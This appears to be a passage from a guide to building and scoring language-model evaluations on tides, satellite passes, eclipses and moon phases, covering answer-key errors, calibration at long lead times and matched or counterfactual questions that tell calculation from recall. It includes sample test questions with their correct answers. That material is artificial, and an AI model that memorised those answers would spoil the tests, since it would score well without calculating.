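Parker tested this shortcut at Port Chicago, 18 nautical miles from the Golden Gate in San Francisco Bay. Low tide there came an average of 2.99 hours later than at the Golden Gate, but the gap ranged from 2.47 to 3.43 hours. Predictions based on the average would therefore be up to 26 minutes early or 31 minutes late, compared with a full calculation for Port Chicago. A model that did the full calculation could then be marked wrong under a half-hour tolerance because of the error in the answer key. Port Chicago has since become a reference station with its own predictions, but testers should still use only harmonic stations.

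Two competent agencies can also publish different times for the same tide. NOC Innovations' *Why are there differences between published tide table information?*, from Britain's National Oceanography Centre, lists different methods and measurement periods among the reasons. It also says that tables whose times differ by 10 or 15 minutes may describe nearly the same tide, because the water level hardly changes around its peak. For a port with a 5-metre range, it gives a change of 4 centimetres within 15 minutes of high tide. A simple cosine wave gives only 2 centimetres.

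The flatter the peak, the less meaning an exact time has. Hart-Davis and colleagues give a formula for how long the water stays within a distance *s* of its peak:

time near peak = (T/π) cos⁻¹(1 − s/A)

Here *T* is the period of the wave, *A* is its height above the average level, and the inverse cosine is in radians. At the invented port, the water stays within 1 centimetre of its peak for about 20 minutes at spring tides and 29 minutes at neap tides. Where high tide is only 20 centimetres above average, the water stays within that centimetre for about 75 minutes. Testers should choose ports with a large range and name the agency whose prediction counts as correct. A tolerance of 30 minutes then allows for ordinary differences in method.

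Questions about height also need a datum. American predictions measure height from mean lower low water, the average height of the lower of each day's two low tides. According to NOAA, this is 0.82 feet below mean sea level at Bayou La Batre Bridge, Alabama, but 3.03 feet below it at North Channel, New York. Some other countries measure from the lowest tide that the moon and sun alone can produce, so the same water level can have two correct heights.

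The American datum is due to change from an average over 1983–2001 to one over 2002–2020. One NOAA fact sheet dates the switch to 2026, while NOAA's *National Tidal Datum Epoch* gives "after 2026". An answer key for tide heights should therefore record which period its datum uses. Changing the datum does not affect the time of high tide, so questions about time are safer.

Daylight saving time can put the tide times in an answer key off by an hour. In March 2026 the developers of a tide app found that NOAA's web page for San Francisco listed a high tide at 5:21 am when the correct local time was 6:21. Latitude 38's *NOAA Tide Page Bug Highlights Risks of Relying on a Single Navigation* (2026) reports that NOAA's staff confirmed the fault. The page had not adjusted for daylight saving, although NOAA's data service for other software appeared to be correct. A tester who copied the answer key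 from that page would have marked every correct answer wrong, even with a tolerance of half an hour.

It is safer to download the predictions from the data service in Greenwich Mean Time and check a few against the station's annual tide table. The tester should also keep a dated copy, because NOAA revises its stations every quarter and may change the adjustments for a subordinate station or remove a station.

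## Preparing satellite-pass questions and their correct answers

A satellite in low orbit crosses an observer's sky in a few minutes. *Constraint-Aware Execution Planning for Hybrid Space-Ground Compute Workloads* (Mitra, 2026) defines a *pass* as beginning when the satellite's elevation, its angle above the horizon, first exceeds a chosen minimum and ending when it drops below that minimum. The natural question is when the pass begins.

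A pass prediction needs a record of the satellite's orbit from the last few days, whereas tide predictions can use measurements that are years old. The US government has published such orbital records since the 1970s. Kelso (2020), in *A New Way to Obtain GP Data (aka TLEs)*, explains that they come from fitting an orbit to tracking observations with SGP4, a standard set of formulas for calculating a satellite's position over time. Each record, called a two-line element set, gives the moment it applies to (its *epoch*), the size, shape and tilt of the orbit, the satellite's place in it, and a number called B* for the effect of air drag.

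### From an element set to a rise time

CelesTrak's *Frequently Asked Questions for Revisiting Spacetrack Report #3* gives the steps for turning an element set into a view from the ground:

1. SGP4 takes the element set and a chosen time, and gives the satellite's position in a frame that does not turn with the Earth.
2. The program rotates that position into a frame fixed to the Earth. The Earth's rotation is predictable enough over a few days that Delta T, which limits eclipse predictions, causes no trouble here.
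3. It subtracts the observer's position, which leaves the line *ρ* from the observer to the satellite.
4. It works out the elevation *e* from that line and the observer's upward direction *u*, a line of length one:

sin e = (ρ · u) / |ρ|

The program repeats this at successive times until *e* crosses the minimum. Mitra's planner uses 30-second steps, so a tester who wants the rise time to the second must also search between the last step below the minimum and the first step above it.

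The choice of minimum elevation affects a pass's rise time and duration. The International Space Station flies about 415 kilometres up. It is 10 degrees above the horizon for an observer 1,380 kilometres from the point beneath it, and on the horizon at about 2,240 kilometres. If it passes directly overhead, it spends nearly 11 minutes above the horizon but less than 7 minutes above 10 degrees, so the two minimums give rise times about two minutes apart. Common tools use different minimums. The pass-finding function in Skyfield, an astronomy library, defaults to 0 degrees, Mitra uses 5, and Open Notify's *International Space Station Pass Predictions* uses 10.

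### How quickly predictions go wrong

Jankovic studied 501 Starlink satellites in three altitude bands, near 540, 550 and 560 kilometres. For each day in April 2026, he took one element set per satellite, ran it forward with SGP4 by about six hours, one day, three days and seven days, and paired it with the later record. After he removed the pairs that spanned a manoeuvre, 24,641 remained. The median error was 0.94 kilometres at six hours, 11.7 at three days and 38.5 at seven days.

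Almost all of this error lies along the satellite's path. Even after a week, the typical sideways and vertical errors were no more than about a kilometre. The satellite is therefore on the predicted track but early or late, and dividing the distance by its speed gives the error in time:

38.5 km ÷ 7.59 km per second = 5.1 seconds

The same calculation gives 0.12 seconds at six hours and 1.5 seconds at three days. These medians combine satellites that behave very differently, as the figures for the band near 550 kilometres show.

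| Age of the element set | Median error, older Starlinks (v1) | Median error, newer Starlinks (v2-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.0 km (0.1 s) | 1.0 km (0.1 s) |
| 1 day | 2.6 km (0.3 s) | 4.5 km (0.6 s) |
| 3 days | 5.6 km (0.7 s) | 25.1 km (3.3 s) |
| 7 days | 15.7 km (2.1 s) | 101.7 km (13.4 s) |

Jankovic fitted the curve error = A × *t*ᵏ to each group, where *t* is the age of the element set. For the older satellites in this band, *k* was 0.75, so doubling the element set's age multiplies the error by about 1.7. For the newer ones, *k* was 1.44, and the same doubling multiplies the error by 2.7.

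The study's weak point is that it treats noisy public records as the truth. Records about five hours apart typically disagreed by 1.11 kilometres, more than the error at six hours, so the six-hour figure mostly reflects noise in the records. At seven days, the same noise is only a few per cent of the error.

### Why a more detailed model did not help

Jankovic also ran every pair through NASA's mission-analysis software, with a detailed gravity field, the pull of the Sun and Moon, the pressure of sunlight and a model of the upper atmosphere. The median errors were larger than SGP4's, at 1.49 kilometres at six hours, 24.5 at three days and 76.0 at seven days. SGP4 was more accurate in 65–75% of pairs, depending on the lead time.

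One reason is that the numbers in an element set are averages that make sense only inside SGP4. *Revisiting Spacetrack Report #3* (by Vallado, Crawford and colleagues), the standard modern reference for the SGP4 code, calls it "invalid" to convert them into an ordinary position and velocity and feed those to another kind of program. The paper also notes that B* tends to absorb errors from elsewhere in the model, so much that it is sometimes negative, which would mean that the air was speeding the satellite up. A detailed model has no such correction and has to rely on an estimate of the satellite's mass and area.

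The comparison also favours SGP4, because Jankovic used SGP4 to compute the "true" position as well, so some of its errors cancel out. The result shows that a tester who starts from public element sets has little to gain from more complex software, but it does not show that SGP4 describes the real orbit better. For the newer satellites near 550 kilometres, the detailed model came closer in 73% of the seven-day pairs. The result also suggests that a language model that can run code may write an elaborate orbital simulation, start it from an element set, and get a worse answer than the standard library would have given.

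### Drag and engine burns over longer periods

A small error in a satellite's predicted height causes a growing error in its predicted position, because a lower orbit is shorter and faster. The time per orbit is proportional to the 3/2 power of the orbit's radius, so a satellite that is a distance *Δa* lower than predicted gains 3π*Δa* along its path with each orbit. At 15 orbits a day, a satellite 100 metres too low moves 14 kilometres further ahead of its predicted position each day, which makes it nearly two seconds earlier.

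Parker and Linares (2024), in *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, followed a satellite that was losing 38 metres of height a day in quiet conditions. If a forecaster's estimate of that rate is wrong by 10%, the predicted pass time will be off by about 1.7 seconds after a week, 32 seconds after a month and 19 minutes after six months, because the error grows with the square of the elapsed time.

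Real drag varies by far more than 10%. During the storm, which heated the upper atmosphere and made it expand, the same satellite lost 180 metres of altitude a day. If that lasted two days, a prediction based on the quiet rate would afterwards drift by another five seconds every day. Nobody could have allowed for this far ahead, since NOAA's forecasts badly underestimated the start of the storm even a day in advance. In a study of more than 500 Starlink satellites, errors in predicting when they would fall out of orbit also grew with geomagnetic activity (*Tracking Reentries of Starlink Satellites During the Rising Phase of Solar Cycle*, 2025).

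Engine burns cause larger errors. A burn along the direction of motion that changes the speed by *Δv* shifts the satellite by about 3*Δv* for every second that follows. The Space Station gets a push of about 1 metre per second roughly once a month (Adamo, 2024, *Garageware ISS Trajectory Prediction Accuracy Assessment*). A forecast that left out this burn would drift by a further 259 kilometres, or 34 seconds, every day. A forecast that had the size of the burn right but put it a week too late would get every later pass wrong by about four minutes. Adamo's home-made forecast was 76 kilometres out in August 2023, four days after a burn of 0.3 metres per second that it had not modelled accurately.

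### Lead time as a test of calibration

Forecasters can therefore compute the time of a pass tomorrow but not of one in six months. The Earth turns almost 5 degrees in 19 minutes, so a 19-minute error also changes the satellite's path across the sky, and a low pass may not happen. Once the error approaches the length of an orbit, about 93 minutes for the Space Station, forecasters no longer know which side of the world the satellite will be on.

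Software does not make this obvious. A model that can run code will usually get a rise time to a fraction of a second for a date six months away, as easily as for tomorrow. If it passes that figure on with high confidence, it has calculated correctly and is still badly calibrated. A tester can look for this by asking for the interval that the model thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true time, at several lead times. (How to score such intervals is a matter for a later section.)

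Jankovic's median errors roughly indicate how wide the intervals should be. If the errors followed a bell curve, a 90% interval would reach about 2.4 times the median error on each side, which is 4 seconds at three days and 12 seconds at a week. Errors differ between satellite types, which makes the real distribution wider, so these are minimum widths. By one month, the interval should be minutes wide for a satellite that may fire its engines. By six months, it should be about one orbital period wide, unless the model answers that nobody can compute the time. A model that always answers "plus or minus five seconds" would do reasonably well at three days but almost always fail at six months.

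When a pass is months away, some uncertainty about its time is unavoidable, because no forecaster can foresee solar storms that far ahead. A wrong time therefore isn't evidence that the model lacked knowledge or miscalculated, but a narrow interval around that time is evidence of overconfidence.

A model might also pass by following a crude rule that distant events are uncertain. Eclipse questions provide a check because the time of an eclipse six months away is known to within a second or two. A model that understands the difference should widen its interval for a distant satellite pass but keep it narrow for a distant eclipse.

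The wording of a question determines what it tests. "What rise time does SGP4 give from this element set?" has an exact answer at any lead time, so a narrow interval is correct and the question suits a test of calculation. To test whether a model's intervals widen with lead time, the tester has to ask when the satellite will actually rise.

Testers can use old orbital element sets to ask about a satellite pass six months ahead without waiting six months for the answer. For example, a tester can give the model an element set from last January, ask about a pass the following July, and compute the correct answer from an element set published within hours of that pass. This works as long as the model cannot look up the later element set.

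### Choosing the satellite and wording the question

A question for a short lead time might read: "This element set has an epoch of 06:00 UTC on 3 December 2026. At what time on 4 December, in UTC, will the satellite first rise above 10 degrees as seen from 51.48° north, 0.00° east, 45 metres above sea level?" The element set would follow, because without it a closed-book model has almost no information for predicting the pass. A time chosen at random within one 93-minute orbit would have about a 1% chance of falling within 30 seconds of the correct one.

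The traditional two-line format ran out of five-digit catalogue numbers on 11 July 2026, and Kelso (2026), in *Usage Policy*, warns that newly catalogued objects will have no two-line element sets. CelesTrak provides the same kind of data in newer formats, some of which label each value by name. The labelled formats also suit a test better, since a model is less likely to misread a labelled value than one identified only by its column.

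The observer's position can be approximate. Moving 10 kilometres along the satellite's track changes the rise time by little more than a second. But the pass should peak well above the minimum elevation, because a small error can eliminate a pass that barely reaches 10 degrees. The question should also be about the pass rather than a sighting. NASA's *Spot the Station* lists when people can see the Space Station, which is only within a few hours of sunrise or sunset.

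For questions with a single correct time, three days is a sensible maximum lead. At that lead, a 30-second tolerance is about nine times the median error for the newer Starlinks. Element sets count as usable for up to two weeks in SatChecker, a satellite-prediction service, but that is too long for an answer key.

Satellites that manoeuvre are the hardest problem. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that its second-generation satellites each averaged about 46 manoeuvres a year, mainly to avoid collisions. If manoeuvres came at random, a satellite would have a 59% chance of making at least one in any week. Parker and Linares found that nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred at about the same time after the May 2024 geomagnetic storm.

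Jankovic flagged a possible manoeuvre whenever the size of the orbit jumped by more than 100 metres between consecutive element sets. He removed 19% of his pairs this way, including 46% of the seven-day pairs near 560 kilometres. The method can miss slow, steady thrust, and *CosmicDancePro* (2026), a study of Starlink during solar storms, names electric engines as a particular difficulty.

Removing satellites from the results because they fired their engines can also distort a calibration test. A model that sensibly allowed for a burn would give a wide interval, which would look too cautious once the tester had thrown out every case with a burn. The tester should therefore tell the model to assume that no burn takes place. Better still, the tester can choose objects with no working engine, such as dead satellites and used rocket stages. Drag still affects these, so objects in high orbits,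 where the air is thinner, are the safest choice.

The Space Station is an exception, because NASA publishes its planned trajectory 15 days ahead, with a list of coming burns, and updates it about three times a week. Adamo found that these forecasts were typically off by 3.9 kilometres, or half a second of flight, by the next update. NASA also keeps the old files. SpaceX also publishes three-day forecasts for Starlink, but *CosmicDancePro* notes that older ones are not available, so a tester has to save them as they appear.

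## Writing questions that tell calculation from recall

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model recalled it or calculated it. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, argues that accuracy cannot distinguish a model that understands physics from one that has seen similar problems before. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because a model that recalls answers well will also get more of those right.

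Matched pairs of questions are more informative than single questions. Both questions in a pair need the same working, but the answer to one is common in published text and the answer to the other is rare or absent. If a model gets only the common answers right, it probably recalled them rather than calculating them.

This works only if the paired questions match closely. *MemoReason* (2026), a test of how much a model's stored knowledge affects its reasoning about a given text, criticises earlier studies that compared an invented data set with a different factual one. A lower score on the invented data could simply mean that its questions were harder. For computable events, both questions in a pair should have the same wording, number of steps, tolerance and chance of a lucky guess.

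### Famous events and tabulated places

The new moon of 2 August 2027 brings a total solar eclipse, so many articles give its time. NASA's *Eclipses During 2027* puts greatest eclipse at 10:07 UT, two minutes after the new moon listed in AstroPixels' *Phases of the Moon*. The next new moon, on 31 August at 17:41, brings no eclipse and gets much less attention. That gives a pair:

- "At what time, in Universal Time, will the Moon be new on 2 August 2027?"
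- "At what time, in Universal Time, will the Moon be new on 31 August 2027?"

This pair compares a common answer with a less common one, but models may have seen both because AstroPixels lists both times. A wrong answer can still show how the model reached it. If the model recalls the eclipse time and adds an average lunar month of 29 days 12 hours 44 minutes, it will answer 22:49, which is about five hours late because this lunar month is shorter than average.

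A tester can get further from published text by changing the place. Luxor, in Egypt, is the city that articles about the 2027 eclipse name most often, and nobody is likely to have printed a time for a random point in the desert east of it:

- "When will totality begin on 2 August 2027 at Luxor, 25.69° north, 32.64° east?"
- "When will totality begin on 2 August 2027 at 25.30° north, 33.60° east?"

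Both questions give coordinates, because otherwise the Luxor question would also test whether the model knows where Luxor is. A full version would also give the height and the time scale. The desert point is roughly 100 kilometres further along the shadow's track. The shadow is 258 kilometres wide and takes 6 minutes 23 seconds to pass, so it moves at about 0.67 kilometres per second and reaches the desert point about two and a half minutes after Luxor. If answers must be within one minute of the correct time, a model that reuses the Luxor time for the desert point will be wrong.

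Tide predictions need local measurements, so for tide questions the tester can keep the same port and choose a date several years ahead, beyond the published tables. The tester can then compute the answer from the port's tidal constants.

Unusual wording can also make a familiar question rare. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) describes tests that substituted less common inputs or a less common format in four kinds of task, including counting and calculating with formulas. A question about the Moon could ask about the new moon on "day 214 of 2027" instead of 2 August. The event and the correct answer stay the same, so a large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model depends on the usual phrasing.

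### Changing the Moon's cycle

A tester can rarely be sure that an answer is missing from the training data. Changing a physical constant gets round most of this problem, because tables describe the real Moon. For example:

"Suppose the Moon's cycle of phases took exactly 28 days, and the Moon was new at 00:00 on 1 January 2027. When would the tenth new moon after that one occur?"

The answer is 280 days later, at 00:00 on 8 October. A model that reverts to the real average month will give 23 October at about 07:20.

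But 28 is easier to multiply than 29.530588, so a model might do better on the altered question for reasons unrelated to memory. A fairer pair uses 29.530588 days in one question and 28.530588 in the other. The correct answers are then 23 October and 13 October, both at about 07:20, and the arithmetic is almost identical.

The change also has to be large enough to show in the answer. If the Moon's cycle takes *S* days, a port takes S/(S − 1) days to come back under the Moon, and the average gap between high tides is half of that:

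gap = 12 hours × S / (S − 1)

| Moon's cycle | Gap between high tides |
|---|---|
| 29.530588 days (real) | 12 h 25 min 14 s |
| 28 days | 12 h 26 min 40 s |
| 15 days | 12 h 51 min 26 s |

With a tolerance of half an hour, a model could ignore the 28-day cycle and still get the next 20 high tides right, but if it ignored a 15-day cycle, it would be wrong by the second high tide.

Changing a law is riskier than changing a constant because it can make the question's other assumptions false, so the tester has to check them all. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a question about a universe in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model has to work out how the force changes when a planet in a "stable, perfectly circular orbit" moves twice as far from its star. The force falls to an eighth, instead of a quarter as under real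 gravity. However, circular orbits are not stable under an inverse-cube law, since a slight push sends the planet spiralling inwards or outwards. A model would therefore be right to object to the question.

### From base-9 arithmetic to invented physics

Wu, Qiu and colleagues made altered-rule tests well known with *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They took 11 tasks that language models did well, changed a rule in each, and compared scores on the original and altered versions. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, where 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. Other tasks used a chess opening with the knights and bishops swapped, or a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero.

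The models, which included GPT-4, usually did better than chance under the new rules but much worse than under the normal ones. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models also did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date, but two parts of the method are still useful.

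A simple question can check whether the model applies the changed rule. Wu and colleagues tested this for base 9 by asking which number follows a given one. For the altered Moon, the tester could ask how many days pass between new moons. A model that answers 29.5 has not applied the premise, so its later answers are weak evidence of its ability to do the arithmetic.

They also caution that base 11 may be harder than base 10 simply because it has an extra digit. They conclude that reasoning and reciting are not strict alternatives, because models that did well under the normal rules tended to do well under the changed ones too.

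*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) later found similar drops in two small models. The model with about 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary questions and 41.2% on questions containing rules that contradicted known facts. The model with about 3 billion parameters fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

Zhang tested much stronger models: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each had to work out the rules of an invented or outdated physics from 10 to 12 everyday descriptions, then use them to make predictions. In one world force was mass times velocity, another followed Aristotle's mechanics, and a third, called Decay World, changed four areas of physics at once. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts in each of the first two worlds and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World they almost always got the direction of a change right, but often got its size wrong by going back to real physics.

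Altered questions should therefore ask for an amount. For instance, a satellite twice as far from the Earth's centre takes 2.83 times as long to complete a circular orbit under real gravity, but would take four times as long under inverse-cube gravity. Asking only whether it would take longer can't reveal that a model has used real gravity by mistake, because the answer is yes in both cases.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) let models experiment in 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces. To pass a world, a model had to both predict how new particles would move and explain the law. The best of eleven models passed about half of the worlds, and the model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models no hint that the physical laws had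 been altered. The models did not investigate some odd results and only partly identified the altered laws.

Discovering a law is much harder than applying one stated in the question, so these pass rates don't reliably indicate how a current model would do on a question about a 28-day Moon. Zhang's finding about the size of changes is the most relevant because the models had already written down the new rules and still reverted to the old ones.

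### Asking for one fact in two forms

A tester can also ask for the same information in two ways, in separate conversations so that the model can't copy its earlier answer. Tables print the times of new and full moons but rarely the gap between them:

- "At what times, in Universal Time, are the new moon of 2 August 2027 and the full moon of 17 August 2027?"
- "How long is it from the new moon of 2 August 2027 to the next full moon?"

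AstroPixels gives 10:05 and 07:29, so the gap is 357 hours 24 minutes. A model that gives both times correctly but says the gap is 354 hours has probably used half an average lunar month instead of subtracting. A tester could spot the contradiction between its answers without an answer key.

If the answers agree, the tester learns less, because the model may have calculated everything or may have remembered the two times and subtracted one from the other.

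Linked questions can also test whether a model's stated confidence is consistent. A tester could ask for the probability that greatest eclipse on 2 August 2027 comes before 10:00 UT and, in another conversation, the probability that it comes at 10:00 UT or later. The two should add up to 100%. If the model gives 70% and 60%, at least one is wrong, regardless of when greatest eclipse occurs.

### False premises and the eclipse of 2 August 2025

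In July 2025, social media posts claimed that the whole world would go dark for six minutes on 2 August. Soch Fact Check's *No terrifying solar eclipse to occur in August 2025* (2025) traces one version to a motivational speaker's video with more than 5 million views. It also found false or misleading headlines from several Pakistani and Indian news outlets. Pavithran (2025) explains in *No solar eclipse on August 2?* that people had probably confused the date with 2 August 2027, when a total eclipse will last over six minutes along a narrow path.

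*The Great Non-Eclipse of August 2* (2025), a note on an astronomy website, refutes the rumour of a solar eclipse on that date in one step, by noting that a solar eclipse requires a new moon and that the Moon had been new on 24 July. AstroPixels puts first quarter, when half of the Moon's face is lit, at 12:41 UT on 1 August. The South African Astronomical Observatory's *What's Up* (2025) gives the same moment in local time, 14:41. On 2 August the Moon was therefore about 100 degrees from the Sun in the sky and could not have covered it.

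A model can work out without a table that there was no solar eclipse on 2 August 2025. NASA's *Eclipses During 2025* lists a partial solar eclipse on 29 March at 10:47 UT. Adding four average lunar months, or 118 days 3 hours, gives a new moon on 25 July at about 13:45 UT. That is more than 18 hours later than the actual new moon, but it is close enough to rule out 2 August, because solar eclipses happen only at new moon.

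The date of the real eclipse is also enough to refute the rumour. There are 730 days between 2 August 2025 and 2 August 2027:

730 / 29.530588 = 24.72 lunar months

Since this is far from a whole number, the Moon can't be new on both dates.

One sample question is "Where will totality last longest during the total solar eclipse of 2 August 2025?" The correct response is that there was no such eclipse. A model that relies on popular text may name Luxor, because some posts about the 2027 eclipse gave the year as 2025.

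However, many articles now correct the 2025 date, including Sky at Night Magazine's *No, there's no total solar eclipse next month* (2025), and a model trained on them could reject that date without working out the Moon's phase. The tester therefore needs false eclipses that nobody has written about. Moving the date of a real eclipse by two years works well. For example, AstroPixels lists a total eclipse on 25 November 2030, and on 25 November 2028 the Moon will be a day past first quarter, as it was on 2 August 2025.

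The test should also include the real date, or a model could score perfectly by always answering that there is no eclipse. The next table shows how different ways of answering would score.

| How the model answers | 2 August 2025 (rumour) | 25 November 2028 (invented) | 25 November 2030 (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any date in a question | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Rejects any date in a question | Right | Right | Wrong |
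| Repeats the rumour but checks other dates | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Repeats the corrections but accepts other dates | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Works out the Moon's phase | Right | Right | Right |
| Remembers a full list of eclipses | Right | Right | Right |

The last two rows are identical, so these questions cannot distinguish calculation from a good memory for eclipse tables. A question with an altered constant can do so: "Suppose new moons came exactly 28 days apart, with one at 00:00 on 1 January 2027. Could there be a solar eclipse on 1 March?" The second new moon after the one on 1 January would fall on 26 February, so the answer is no. A model that used the real average month would put a new moon on 1 March and answer yes.

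The size of the shift determines how difficult the question is. Three years is 37.08 lunar months, so the Moon was only two days short of new on 2 August 2024, and a model would need a more accurate calculation to reject an eclipse on that date. Nineteen years is a bad choice because it is almost exactly 235 lunar months. Moving the 2027 eclipse back by 19 years gives 2 August 2008, one day after a real total eclipse.

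Testers can check the Moon's phase on a proposed date with the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Dates of Primary Phases of the Moon*, which covers 1700 to 2100. News articles, including fact-checks, are a less reliable source for the answer key. Fact Crescendo's *No Solar Eclipse Occurred on August 2, 2025* (2025) rightly rejects the rumour of an eclipse on that date but calls the eclipse of 21 September the only solar eclipse of 2025, although there was another on 29 March.

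### Comparing accuracy and confidence across pairs

Suppose a tester asks 100 matched pairs, each with a famous event and an obscure one, and gets these results:

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 55 |
| Only the famous event right | 25 |
| Only the obscure event right | 5 |
| Both wrong | 15 |

The model answers 80% of the questions about famous events correctly and 60% of those about obscure ones, a drop of 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 5 points. The evidence for a difference comes from the 30 pairs in which it got exactly one question right. If fame made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either event, and a split of at least 25 to 5 in favour of the famous events would happen about once in 6,000 tests.

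The tester should then check whether confidence fell along with accuracy. If the model averaged 85% confidence and 80% accuracy on the famous events, but 82% confidence and 60% accuracy on the obscure ones, it was overconfident by 5 points on the first group and 22 points on the second. A well-calibrated model's confidence would also have fallen by about 20 points.

A model that only recalls should do well on printed answers and no better than guessing on unprinted ones, however short the arithmetic. A model that calculates should make more errors as the arithmetic gets longer. If each step is right with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils the answer, a calculation with *n* steps is right with probability pⁿ.

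| Steps | Accuracy if each step is 98% reliable | Accuracy if each step is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 20 | 67% | 98% |
| 40 | 45% | 96% |

Real models don't follow this formula exactly, since they can notice and correct their mistakes. But it shows why a gradual decline in accuracy points to calculation, and why the absence of a decline is only weak evidence of recall. Wu and colleagues found that as numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, and took this as a sign of memory. But a model that calculates very reliably would also show almost no decline.

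Altered questions of the same length help separate these explanations. If accuracy stays high for both the real month and the altered one, the model is probably calculating reliably. If accuracy declines only for the altered month, memory is probably helping with the real one.

The tester should also look at the wrong answers. In the question with a month of 28.530588 days, random arithmetic mistakes would scatter the answers over many dates. If most of the wrong answers are 23 October, the correct date for the real length of the month, the model has ignored the altered constant.

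### Accurate orbits from a nonsensical law

Even a model that predicts new events accurately may not have learned the physics behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) showed this with a small transformer (109 million parameters), the type of neural network that most language models use. They trained it only on coordinates from ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun.

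The network predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit to the data. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further on the gravitational force acting on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law, this should have been easy, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them.

The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each set. The program found a different, nonsensical law for each sample, and three of the five formulas left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from a simple method that used the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, so the program did not cause the bad formulas.

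Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with three chat models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, the trial covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since appeared.

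In a reply, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the first network failed because of how its designers had set it up. They also used small transformers trained on orbits, and made three changes:

- **Continuous positions.** The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, so that nearby positions looked similar from the start.
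- **Noise during training.** Small errors in ordinary numbers build up quickly when a network predicts one position after another. Adding random noise to the earlier positions taught the network to cope with such errors.
- **A short memory.** Newton's law needs only a planet's present position and velocity, which two successive positions are enough to estimate. The researchers therefore let one network see only the last two positions.

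With all three changes, they could read the gravitational force from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When the network had access to 100 positions, they could read the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9), but they could read the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly. That network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have done before Newton. Its long-range predictions were also more accurate.

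The reply by Liu and colleagues doesn't fully answer the original result. They used a simpler set of orbits and looked for the force inside the network, where a quantity can be present without affecting the network's answers. Vafa and colleagues tested what their network did with a new task.

Neither study shows how a chat model answers a question about an eclipse, but both show that a method can make accurate predictions without using the law of gravity. Adding a Saros to the date of an old eclipse is one such method. It counts as calculation, but it would give the wrong answer to a question based on a different law of gravity.

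### Why written working is weak evidence

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer doesn't reliably show whether they calculated the answer or recalled it. A model that has memorized 10:05 as the time of the new moon on 2 August 2027 can write plausible steps that end at 10:05, and the steps will look the same as a real calculation.

A model's written reasoning can also fail to reflect the evidence. Wiemann and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues that examined models' written reasoning on problems in eight scientific fields. The models ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised their conclusions after contrary evidence in only 26%, even when they reached correct answers.

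Asking a model to check its own work doesn't solve the problem. When Zhang's models reviewed attempts that contained an earlier error, they reported no error at least two-thirds of the time.

Wu and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made answers worse. For example, it made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 less accurate at placing chords on a guitar with standard tuning. The models may have memorised the finger positions and made mistakes when they tried to derive them, or they may have overcomplicated an easy task.

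A better test is to change a number in the working and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes that the Moon was new on 25 July, adds 29.5 days and predicts the next new moon for 23 or 24 August. The tester changes 25 July to 28 July in the working, gives it to the model in a new conversation and asks the model to finish. If the model now says 26 or 27 August, it used the date. If it still says 23 or 24 August, the answer probably came from somewhere else. The tester should tell the model to assume the new date is correct, because otherwise a good model might notice the error and fix it.

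A model's written working is more useful for finding out why an answer is wrong. It can show, for example, that the model used the wrong time zone or counted a month as 29 days.

### Recalled constants with correct arithmetic

Most successful answers will involve both recall and calculation. To predict a new moon, a closed-book model has to recall the length of the lunar month and the date of at least one earlier new moon before it can calculate the date. This can reasonably be called calculation because the model did not recall the answer itself, but the result depends on the accuracy of the numbers it recalled.

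The pattern of errors can show which part of the calculation failed. Suppose a tester asks when the new moon will fall after 1, 12 and 100 average months, and the model uses 29.5 days instead of 29.530588. Its answer will be 44 minutes early after one month, almost 9 hours early after 12, and three days early after 100. A wrong starting date would make every answer wrong by the same amount, and arithmetic slips would produce scattered errors. Real new moons also come several hours before or after the average, so with real dates the drift becomes clear only over several dozen months.

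The tester can confirm the cause of the errors by stating the number that the model would otherwise have to recall, as the tide questions do with the port's constants. If the errors disappear when the question gives the length of the month, the arithmetic was sound and the remembered value was wrong.

A well-calibrated model's uncertainty about a date should also include its uncertainty about the constants it recalls. If it is unsure whether the lunar month is 29.5 or 29.53 days, its uncertainty about the date should grow by about three-quarters of an hour with every month it adds. A model that gives the same narrow interval for next month and for a date 100 months away has left this uncertainty out of its calculation.

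## Running the test with and without tools, and how models have done

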